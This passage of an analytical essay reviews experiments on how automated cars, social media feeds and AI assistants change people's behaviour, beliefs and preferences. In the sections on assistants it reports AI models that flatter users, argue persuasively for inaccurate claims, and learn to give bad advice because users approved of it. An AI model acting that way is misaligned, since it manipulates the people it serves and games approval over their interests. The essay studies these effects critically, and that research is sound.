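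That matters for the argument that steering a driver is milder than changing her preferences because she keeps the standards by which she can object. The participants did keep their standards, and with the standard planner they acted on them by learning what the car would do and avoiding it. With the adaptive planner they still wanted to make progress but were less able to. The car was also rewarded for slowing them down, so its lasting influence worked against them.

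### Bullying a cautious car

A car can also teach people a strategy without planning to influence them. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played a simple online game in which two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts closer to the bridge has right of way. Players used the arrow keys to move forwards or backwards. They played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

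For 18 players, the computer's car was merely cautious. It took its turn when it had the right of way but reversed off the bridge if the player drove on anyway. Cooper and colleagues called it bullying when a player forced the car back and finished first, or blocked it until time ran out.

The other 37 players met a car that retaliated. If a player bullied it in one round, it drove onto the bridge in the next and held the player up for about 18 seconds before finishing its crossing, leaving the player about 2 cents. It also sounded its horn while a player was bullying it and throughout a punishing round. If the player then behaved, the car went back to normal.

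About 15% of players in each group never bullied the car. The others responded to the two cars very differently:

| Players who bullied at least once | Cautious car | Retaliating car |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once and stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied again | 16 | 17 |

The difference is significant (p = .0016), and most of the 17 who tried again against the retaliating car gave up after a few rounds. Cooper and colleagues did not test a car that only honked or one that only blocked, so the horn may explain part of the effect.

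Players' comments suggest that the money mattered most. One wrote that a single punishment was enough to show him that he soon lost anything he gained by barging through. In the simplified version of the game that the researchers used to compute the punishment, going first was worth about 2 cents more than going second, while a punishing round cost 8 to 10 cents. A player who cared only about money would have bullied the cautious car but not the punishing one.

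When Cooper and colleagues asked the players afterwards how fair each side had been, 91% of those who met the cautious car called its driving fair, but only 32% said the same of their own. In the other group, 73% called their own driving fair. One player who bullied the cautious car described it as completely submissive and said, "I just did whatever was in my own best interests." Many of the people who bullied it had changed their strategy but evidently still believed that they should have waited.

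The cautious car also complicates the idea of a baseline in which the system does nothing. Cooper and colleagues gave it no goal of influencing anyone, yet 16 out of 18 people learned to ignore its right of way because it backed down every time.

### Drivers who stop taking turns

An automated system can also change how people treat one another. For *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive palm-sized robot cars over the internet, watching through a camera on the car. In each of ten rounds, the same two people drove towards each other from opposite ends of a single-lane road. Each earned up to $1.50 a round, depending on how quickly they reached the far end, and nothing if they crashed or took longer than 30 seconds. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's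 speed by 75%.

The best arrangement for two people with ordinary cars is to take turns swerving. Some pairs had cars that braked automatically when they came close to an obstacle, others had cars that swerved automatically at the last moment, and others had cars that did both. An illustration with invented numbers shows how the aids alter the choice. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 points and swerving by hand costs 4:

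| What you do | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve by hand | 6 | 6 |
| Go straight, no aid | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | 7 | 10 |
| Go straight, steering and braking aids | 5 | 10 |

With no aid, a driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve. Automatic steering makes it best to go straight whatever the other driver does, because the car will swerve if necessary and lose less time than if the driver swerved by hand. When the car also brakes, the automatic swerve becomes slower than swerving by hand, so it's again better to swerve by hand if the other driver is going straight, but the gain is 1 point instead of 6.

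In half of the pairs, drivers could also send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The share of rounds in which pairs took turns was:

| Aid | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking made people more likely to give way (48.6% of rounds, up from 34.6%, in the pairs without messages), probably because it gave them more time to see what the other driver was doing. Automatic steering eliminated turn-taking. People also sped up, swerved later and sent fewer messages.

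With both aids, taking turns would have paid best, but people rarely did it. Shirado and colleagues think this may be because the aids remove the sense that the two drivers have a problem to solve together. A weaker incentive may also explain part of it, since neither driver risked a head-on crash by refusing to yield.

Among players who could send messages, those with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without aids. They also earned more than the players who had managed to take turns, but they were no more satisfied with their partners. People were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of how much they had earned.

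Shirado and colleagues go further and conclude that automatic steering changed most people's social value orientation, a psychologist's term for how much weight someone gives to another person's rewards compared with their own. If that were right, the aid would have changed something close to a preference. They calculated it from how each person drove, as an angle:

$$\phi = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{reward to the other driver}}{\text{reward to oneself}}\right)$$

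An angle close to zero counts as purely self-interested. Without messages, the share of purely self-interested driving rose from 14.4% with no aid to 88.0% with automatic steering, and with messages it rose from 13.0% to 70.7%.

However, the calculation does not count the machine's swerves as the driver's. Players left the swerve to the machine in 88.3% of rounds without messages and 71.0% with them, which is almost exactly how often the researchers classed them as self-interested. The angle therefore seems to mainly reflect use of the aid. Even someone who cares a good deal about other drivers would have little reason to swerve by hand in a car that avoids collisions.

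Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared the physical robot cars with virtual ones, using 240 people in pairs. Again, nobody with automatic steering took turns, in either kind of car. The figures for the physical cars are so close to those of 2023 that the two samples may overlap, so the virtual-car results are more clearly new. One player with automatic steering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver or how they performed." Another, who had no aid and had taken turns with a partner, reported behaving the same way in real life. Both comments fit people with ordinary manners in different situations.

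### After the system is gone

In the experiments described so far, researchers measured the system's effect while people were still interacting with it. Shirado and colleagues tested for carryover in 2023 with 30 pairs of drivers, all of whom could send messages. Fifteen pairs drove without an aid for five rounds, then with automatic steering for five more. With automatic steering, they immediately gave way less often (P < 0.001), drove faster and sent fewer messages.

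The researchers gave the other fifteen pairs automatic steering, then removed it after the fifth round and told them so. The drivers then gave way about as often as the researchers estimated they would have with the aid still on (P = 0.826), and their speed and use of messages did not change significantly either. This suggests that the effect outlasted the aid, since otherwise they should have begun to give way like other unaided drivers.

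This is the best evidence in these experiments that a driving system's influence can outlast the system, but it is weak. A non-significant result from only 15 pairs does not show that nothing changed. These pairs had also used the aid from the start, so they had no habit of taking turns to go back to. Even pairs who drove unaided for all ten rounds took turns in only about a quarter of them, so five rounds may have been too few for a new arrangement to develop. Only the pairs who began without the aid could have lost an existing habit, and the researchers never switched the aid off again for them.

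Each driver also kept the same partner throughout. Someone who has watched her partner drive straight at her five times has good reason to expect it a sixth time, whatever she thinks about courtesy. Pairing her with a new partner who had never used the aid would have shown whether the effect came from a belief about one person or a habit she carried over to others. The task lasted about 18 minutes, so it can't show what happens after a week.

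A study of following distances points the other way. Automated vehicles can travel in platoons, with gaps too short for a human driver to keep safely. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy and colleagues, 2014), people drove in a simulator beside platoons that kept gaps of either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds, about 9 or 43 metres at 110 kilometres an hour. Beside the short-gap platoon, people followed the vehicle in front of them more closely and spent more time less than a second behind it. The researchers found no carryover from driving beside one platoon to driving beside the other.

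The two results are compatible. A driver beside a platoon may copy what they see and stop once it is out of sight. In the game with robot cars, each driver's best move depended on what the other would do, and neither could safely change moves alone. An arrangement between two people can therefore persist even if neither would choose it if they were starting over. That would make carryover more likely at junctions and merges, where drivers have to coordinate, than in how closely someone follows the car ahead, though neither study tested this directly.

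### Measuring what drivers want

These experiments measured some parts of a driver much better than others. Gouy and colleagues measured an action, the following gap, and whether it lasted. The rest compare as follows:

| Experiment | Action | Expectation | Strategy | Social norm | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 planner | Speed, position, who crossed first | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
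| Sagheb and colleagues, driving | Progress, collisions, yielding | Rating of how predictable the car was | Change over repeated trials; rating of own change | Not measured | Set by the on-screen score |
| Sagheb and colleagues, drone | Who gave way, from the drone's reversing time | Not measured | Early and late crossings compared | Not measured | Set by the task of building a tower |
| Cooper and colleagues | Bullying in each round | Comments only | Repeated bullying | Ratings of fairness | Set by payment |
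| Shirado and colleagues, 2023 and 2025 | Swerves, speed, messages | Comments only | Turn-taking | Inferred from turn-taking | Set by payment; concern for others inferred from driving |

None of these experiments measured whether drivers' goals or preferences had changed, for example by asking them what they cared about on the road before and after the encounters. The closest measure of a norm was Cooper and colleagues' question about fairness, which they asked only once, at the end.

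The designs also make a change of goal hard to detect. Researchers gave people a fixed goal, in points or cents, so that they could interpret the behaviour. As with the commuter who blocks cars, Sagheb and colleagues could not have distinguished a participant who enjoyed getting past from one who only wanted the points.

Cooper and colleagues came closest to separating a change in actions from a change in preferences, because their retaliating car made bullying expensive. Someone who bullied only for money had reason to stop after the first punishment, and 14 people did. The 17 who tried again may have enjoyed it, wanted to see whether the car would do the same thing twice, or not understood the connection. Another block of rounds, in which players earned the same amount however they drove, would have helped, because anyone who still forced the car off the bridge would have been doing it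 out of habit or for its own sake. The researchers could have told these apart by asking, or by charging a cent each time.

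## Randomised trials of feeds and AI assistants

The driving experiments paid people to pursue a fixed goal, so they could hardly detect a change of goals. In trials of feeds and assistants, people start with their own goals. Researchers alter the system for a randomly chosen group, ask everyone the same questions, and compare that group's answers with those of people whose system stayed the same. Most of the questions are about people's beliefs or their feelings about political opponents. Few ask people to rank one outcome against another, so the trials reveal more about beliefs and attitudes than about preferences.

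### Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments during the 2020 US election. Nearly 200,000 users volunteered after seeing an invitation in their feeds, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. For three months, some kept the usual ranking and the others saw the newest posts first. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources made up a larger share of their feeds on both platforms, and uncivil posts made up a smaller share on Facebook. But the chronological feed did not significantly change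 how polarised their views on political issues were, their feelings towards the other party (affective polarisation) or their political knowledge.

The blogger tecunningham (2023) calculated that any effect on affective polarisation in this experiment and two related ones was below 0.03 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the effect would be less than three quarters of a point.

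Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly see posts they agree with. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, they studied 23,377 Facebook users and moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for some of them for three months. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, and Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

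The same experiment offers a little evidence that people's tastes did not adapt to the new feed. The treated group reacted to fewer like-minded posts in total, but to a larger proportion of the ones they saw. If their tastes had adapted, as Elster's theory of sour grapes suggests they might, that proportion would probably have fallen. The evidence is weak, because the like-minded posts that still reached people may have been the most appealing ones.

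Removing political advertisements also made no detectable difference. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, in which researchers removed the advertisements for a randomly chosen group during the six weeks before the election. Most presidential advertisements were aimed at the party's own supporters, so there may have been little persuasion to remove.

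These trials are large and careful, but Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not account for temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm. Facebook made these changes after the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so for part of the trial the control group used a feed that had been altered to be less harmful than usual. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) says of a later paper from the collaboration that volunteers may not represent other users and that every measuring instrument belonged to Meta. However, Nyhan and colleagues say that the academics took no money from Meta and controlled the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block publication.

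### Switching it on at X

The Meta trials switched off an algorithm that people were already using, which would not reveal any lasting change it had made to their views years earlier. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching an algorithm on as well as off, in the summer of 2023 and without the platform's cooperation. X's default feed is algorithmic and includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, but at that time users could choose a chronological feed of the accounts they did follow. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the trial, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

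Among the chronological users, switching to the algorithm increased engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 (P = 0.004). Among the algorithmic users, switching to the chronological feed moved these opinions by only 0.02 (P = 0.453). Neither switch significantly affected party allegiance, affective polarisation or life satisfaction.

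The raw percentages show the pattern more clearly than the averages do:

| Share of users who | Chronological throughout | Switched to the algorithm | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
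| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, new users of the algorithm held roughly the same views as people who had used it all along, and the views of people who stopped using it had barely changed. This is what one would expect if the algorithm had already affected its regular users' views and the effect had lasted.

However, the trial did not move anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back. The evidence that the effect persists after a return to the chronological feed comes from people who had chosen the algorithmic feed before the trial. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got the same result, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it.

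Gauthier and colleagues also found a plausible reason why the effect would last. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative political activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it would keep showing those activists' posts. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained, or would have contained, 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched.

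That explanation makes the finding harder to classify. A preference change has to outlast its cause, and here the cause may not have ended, because accounts the algorithm recommended had become part of the user's own list. A person could keep her new opinions about Ukraine because her feed renews them every day, and lose them within a month if somebody cleared the list. To tell a lasting change in the person from a lasting change in her surroundings, researchers would have to switch people to the algorithmic feed, switch them back, and restore the original list of accounts for half of them.

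Most of the opinions in the index are beliefs or judgements, but one component is closer to a preference. Participants ranked policy areas by priority, and those who switched to the algorithm gave 0.11 standard deviations more weight to issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. But a person may rank crime higher because she now thinks there is more of it, without caring more about any given amount of crime.

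The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, whereas political identity may take much longer to change than a trial of several weeks allows. This fits research that Kanwal and Tran cite, in which making a choice changes people's preferences mainly when those were initially weak or uncertain. People's views about a foreign president are usually less settled than their loyalty to a party they have voted for over decades.

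Attitudes have also resisted change in short trials. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, gave each participant a week of X's algorithmic feed and a week of the chronological one. They found a gap between how people behaved and what they thought, and concluded that changing a feed affects attitudes less than behaviour.

### A week with less hostility

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of these changes may cancel out, as when uncivil posts become rarer and untrustworthy ones more common. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied only people's exposure to posts on X expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. They wrote a browser extension that used a language model to find these posts. It pushed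 them far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed one or the other in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, the altered feeds ran for seven days, and the researchers surveyed everyone the day after.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (P = 0.035). Those who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.5 points colder (P = 0.036). Both confidence intervals come close to zero, with their nearest ends at 0.15 and −0.17. In surveys embedded in the feed, people also reported 4 to 5 points less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and that much more when they saw more. The survey after the trial found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect on mood had probably faded.

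Most participants (74.2%) said they had not noticed the extension changing their experience of X, so they had no reason to make allowances for the new ranking. Susser and his colleagues object to covert influence for this reason, although these participants had agreed to the experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues say their effects match about three years of change in the national average. This comparison conveys the size of the effects but can mislead about their duration, because a national trend consists of changes that lasted from year to year, while participants in this trial reported their feelings one day after it ended. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* used an even more immediate measure, and found that users felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts chosen by an engagement-based algorithm than after reading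 posts from a chronological feed. It also states that lasting effects remain unclear.

### How the feed trials fit together

The trials disagree less than their headline findings suggest, because they changed different things:

| Trial | What moved | What did not move significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, algorithm off, 3 months | Time on the platform, types of post seen | Polarisation, political knowledge |
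| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off, 7 weeks, 3,759 people | None of the main outcomes | Engagement, opinions, party allegiance, affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on, 7 weeks, 1,206 people | Engagement, accounts followed, opinions on current events | Party allegiance, affective polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts only, 7 days | Warmth towards the other party, mood while scrolling | Engagement, mood afterwards |

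Both trials that switched an algorithm off found no effect on political attitudes. The best explanation for the difference at X is that the effect depends on the starting point. Affective polarisation changed only when researchers targeted hostile posts directly, cutting them by 91% or adding 23% more. Switching to a chronological feed is much less targeted.

The positive results are also more fragile. The finding at X is based on 1,206 people, and its P values range from 0.004 to 0.026 for the combined measures of opinion. The sample was too small to show reliably which groups were affected, though the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents. The null results come from much larger samples, but the Meta results all come from two platforms during one election.

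Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a month and found that this reduced political polarisation. The blogger tecunningham examined the components of the measure behind that finding. The most affected component asked people how often they had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook could change their answers by changing what news they saw, even if their feelings about the parties stayed the same. Without that question, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. The trial's two measures of affective polarisation also showed no significant effect.

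### Assistants that argue

A feed influences people mainly by choosing what they see, but an assistant can answer their objections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran the best-known trial, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory and asked each to describe it and the evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations about the theory reduced belief by about 20% on average (for example,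 from 80 to 64), and the reduction was still there two months later. People also became less likely to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned.

This is Bob's story in reverse, but the comparison with a feed is limited. The assistant gave people reasons they could check, and a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of its claims as true. The trial measured belief and some intentions about how to act. Someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked may still want the same things from life.

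An assistant can also argue persuasively for false conclusions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. A single conversation can therefore change political opinions for at least a month.

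People can change their survey answers without giving anything up, which is one reason to look at behaviour too. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. However, a donation does not show whether the donor now cares more about the cause or only believes that the money will do more good.

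### Assistants that flatter

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on the effects of an assistant that takes the user's side. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering assistant or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who had the flattering assistant became about a quarter surer that they had been in the right and about a tenth less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

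The ratings matter because developers train assistants on them. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to give bad advice because simulated users approved of it. Cheng and her colleagues show that real people also approve of advice that makes them less willing to mend a quarrel. They did not retrain a model on those ratings, so their trial does not show whether doing so would produce more such advice. Each conversation happened only once, so the trial also provides little evidence about how long the effect lasts.

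It is also unclear whether the person's beliefs or preferences changed. Someone who will no longer apologise may have come to believe that she did nothing wrong, in which case her sister's account of the argument could change her mind. Or she may care less about the relationship. Cheng and colleagues measured the belief directly and found that it shifted in the expected direction. That shift could explain the change in intentions without any change in preferences.

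### Wanting and liking

People may keep going back to an assistant without preferring it. Neuroscientists who study addiction, notably Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, distinguish wanting something (how strongly a person is drawn to seek it) from liking it (how much the person enjoys it). The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting can grow while liking declines. Parfit's imaginary drug, which people crave every morning and never enjoy, is an extreme case.

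Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar separation in randomised trials with 3,532 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Some participants talked to a chatbot repeatedly over a month. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over the month, people found the relationship-seeking chatbot less appealing (liking) but became more attached to it (wanting).

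An invented example shows why enjoyment and feeling drawn to a chatbot should be measured separately. Suppose a woman enjoys her conversations at 7 out of 10 in the first week and feels drawn to them at 4. In the fourth week, she enjoys them at 5 and feels drawn to them at 6. Judging by the company's usage log, which records her coming back more often, she seems to have grown to prefer the chatbot. Judging by a questionnaire about enjoyment, she seems to prefer it less. The average of her two scores is 5.5 in both weeks, so it shows no change.

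Neither score measures her preference. That would require asking her whether, on reflection, she would choose an evening with the chatbot over an evening with friends. She might say she would rather see her friends, but open the app anyway. A system that learned a reward function from her visits would record that she wanted the chatbot more than anything else that evening, and would serve her accordingly. Similarly, X's algorithm increased engagement without significantly improving life satisfaction.

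### Changing a belief and changing a taste

It is tempting to combine all these trials into one average for the influence of AI on people. But a belief and a taste enter a decision at different points, even when they lead to the same action. Take Alice, whose assistant soothes her worries about fast food, and suppose that she scores a meal by

$$U = 5 - p \times h$$

where 5 is the pleasure of eating it, $p$ is the chance she gives to its harming her, and $h$ is how much she would mind the harm. At first, $p$ is 0.2 and $h$ is 40, so the meal is worth −3 and she refuses it. One assistant persuades her that the chance is only 0.1. Another leaves the chance at 0.2 but, over months of cheerful conversation, makes her mind the harm half as much. The meal is now worth +1 in both cases, and she eats it.

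Then a doctor convinces her that the chance really is 0.2. With the persuasive assistant, the meal's value to her goes back to −3 and she stops eating fast food. With the soothing assistant, it stays at +1, because she already knew the risk. A trial that counted only meals would find the same effect size for both, though the persuasive assistant caused a mistake that a fact can correct and the soothing one changed what she cares about.

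Another reason to keep the totals apart is that researchers can check whether a new belief is more accurate than the old one, but can't do the same for a new taste for cookery videos. Costello and colleagues checked accuracy by having a fact-checker assess the assistant's claims. The two kinds of change may also last for different reasons. A person can remember a good argument without hearing it again, whereas a taste acquired by exposure may need more exposure to last.

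In practice, there is no neat split in which exposure changes tastes and argument changes beliefs. The activist posts on X contain claims about the world as well as repeated images and slogans, so Gauthier and colleagues may have measured a change of belief through exposure. Kanwal and Tran argue that digital platforms shape preferences less by direct persuasion than by patterns of exposure, but none of the feed trials tested this on an ordinary taste, such as a preference between politics and cookery. These trials measured this kind of influence least, though it is the kind in the story of the feed user with a new taste.

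### From weeks to years

Suppose that each week with a system moves an attitude by $e$, and that a fraction $d$ of whatever has built up fades every week. After $n$ weeks the total effect is

$$E_n = e\,\frac{1-(1-d)^n}{d}$$

which levels off at $e/d$, unless nothing fades, in which case it is simply $n \times e$. The 2.1 points of extra warmth that Piccardi and colleagues found after one week could therefore lead to very different results after a year with the same feed:

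| Fades each week | Effect after 1 week | Effect after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 points | 110 points, which is off the scale |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 21 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |

The trial's data cannot distinguish between these rows, because participants answered only one survey, the day after. A real effect would probably also shrink as people got used to the feed, which the formula ignores. Still, the formula shows why one follow-up survey several weeks after a trial ends would be more useful than several hundred extra participants.

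The same calculation applies to null results. Suppose the Facebook trial could have missed an effect on affective polarisation of up to 0.03 standard deviations. The trial surveyed people after about six and a half weeks on average. If half of any effect fades each week, the missed effect would already have levelled off by then, and would still be at most about 0.03 after a year or a decade. If nothing fades, it could reach 0.24 in a year. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect that appears quickly, but weak evidence against a small one that accumulates.

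The persuasion trials suggest that effects fade at different rates. The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted two months with little sign of decay, while more than half of the change in political opinions disappeared within one month. Neither result can be applied directly to a feed, because a feed renews its influence every day.

Years of use would also involve other people. The Meta trials, including the one by Nyhan and colleagues, changed individual users' feeds while their friends' feeds stayed the same. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, making everyone's feed angrier, including the control group's. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the trial by Guess and colleagues did not cover this possibility. Shirado and colleagues could see turn-taking collapse between drivers because they gave both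 people in a pair the same aid.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), an analysis rather than a trial, compared effects on individuals with effects on the debate as a whole. It found that a chronological feed consistently reduced the debate's segregation, although trials had found no significant effect on individuals' polarisation. The chronological feed also increased engagement in about a third of the months covered, so the result of a seven-week trial may depend on when researchers run it.

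The Facebook trials cut one person's exposure to political content on one platform by about 15% for a month and a half. To allow for everything this leaves out, the blogger tecunningham guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times larger than such a trial would measure, and concludes that the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth in US affective polarisation. But even the upper figure covers only about half of that growth, since 10 to 20 times 0.03 is 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, and polarisation grew by 1.1 over forty years.

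The blogger also has other reasons to doubt that social media is the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation in the United States had been rising for about twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent increase. These comparisons cover decades, unlike the trials here, but countries and generations were not randomly assigned to social media.

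## What is seen on public roads and in everyday use

In the simulator studies, drivers learned within a dozen encounters to get past a car that gave way, but they were playing for points. On public roads, people risk their own cars and have real appointments to keep. Researchers can look for the same habits in ordinary traffic because Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has put driverless cars in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

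### Cutting in ahead of an automated car

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 clips of about nine seconds each, recorded by Waymo cars whose sensors track every vehicle around them. They looked for drivers who changed lanes into the space just ahead of another car, and found 706 such cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars nearby.

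| | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the driver cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers left about 2 metres less in front of a Waymo than in front of other cars, and most of that difference remained when the researchers compared only cars travelling at similar speeds. They suggest that some drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car they know will not contest the gap, while others may have come to expect smooth, reliable braking and accept a shorter gap without thinking about it. Either way, the driver's expectations or strategy would have changed, but not necessarily what she wants from the trip.

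The shorter gap was not necessarily more dangerous. A car that is ahead and going faster is pulling away, although Alhuraish and colleagues describe the speed difference as a higher closing speed. If those median speeds held, the 2-metre difference would disappear in under two and a half seconds. The paper also gives 12.1 metres as the median smallest distance during the whole lane change ahead of a Waymo, which is longer than the 7.58-metre gap on entering the lane. That is impossible if the researchers measured both distances as they define them.

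They also acknowledge that Waymos leave more space in front of them, which may itself make shorter gaps possible, and that the recordings can't show what a driver intended.

Alhuraish and colleagues also summarise research on drivers who follow an automated car. Using Waymo's recordings, Wen, He and colleagues (2022) found that people followed automated cars at shorter time headways (the number of seconds by which one car trails another) than human-driven ones, and that their driving was more volatile. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) also measured shorter headways behind an automated car. Soni and colleagues (2022) found the same in a field experiment and attributed it to drivers exploiting the car's defensive style.

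All these recordings are short. *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) uses a Lyft dataset with more than 70,000 stretches of one car following another, but the human drivers' stretches it analyzes average about a minute and a half. Clips this short can't show whether someone who follows a Waymo closely on Monday also follows a human driver closely on Tuesday.

### Going first because the car will stop

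When a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides in San Francisco, pedestrians and drivers kept well clear of the car. Some people have since become bolder. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a video by Riley Rojas, who says she goes first at stop signs even when it is the Waymo's turn, because she knows the car will stop. Players in Cooper and colleagues' study did the same to the cautious car at the one-lane bridge.

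Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* explains why pedestrians might do this too. Someone who wants to cross against the traffic has to consider the law, local custom and the risk that a car won't stop. That risk is the strongest reason to wait, and it largely disappears if robotaxis always brake. The newsletter reports that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn this.

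These are anecdotes, and Rojas chose to publish hers. Nobody recorded how she drove before Waymos came to Austin, so she may already have been pushy at stop signs before then.

Crash reports are more systematic, but they show a different problem. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* draws on reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo had stopped at a sign or a light and 6 in which it was yielding. One SUV driver cut in front of a Waymo and then reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose. But most drivers who run into the back of a car did not expect it to be there or to stop, whereas Rojas relies on the car stopping. Crash reports also leave out every time someone pushed in without causing a crash.

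Waymos have never been certain to stop for pedestrians. Ionescu's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield to him at a marked crossing in San Francisco.

### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

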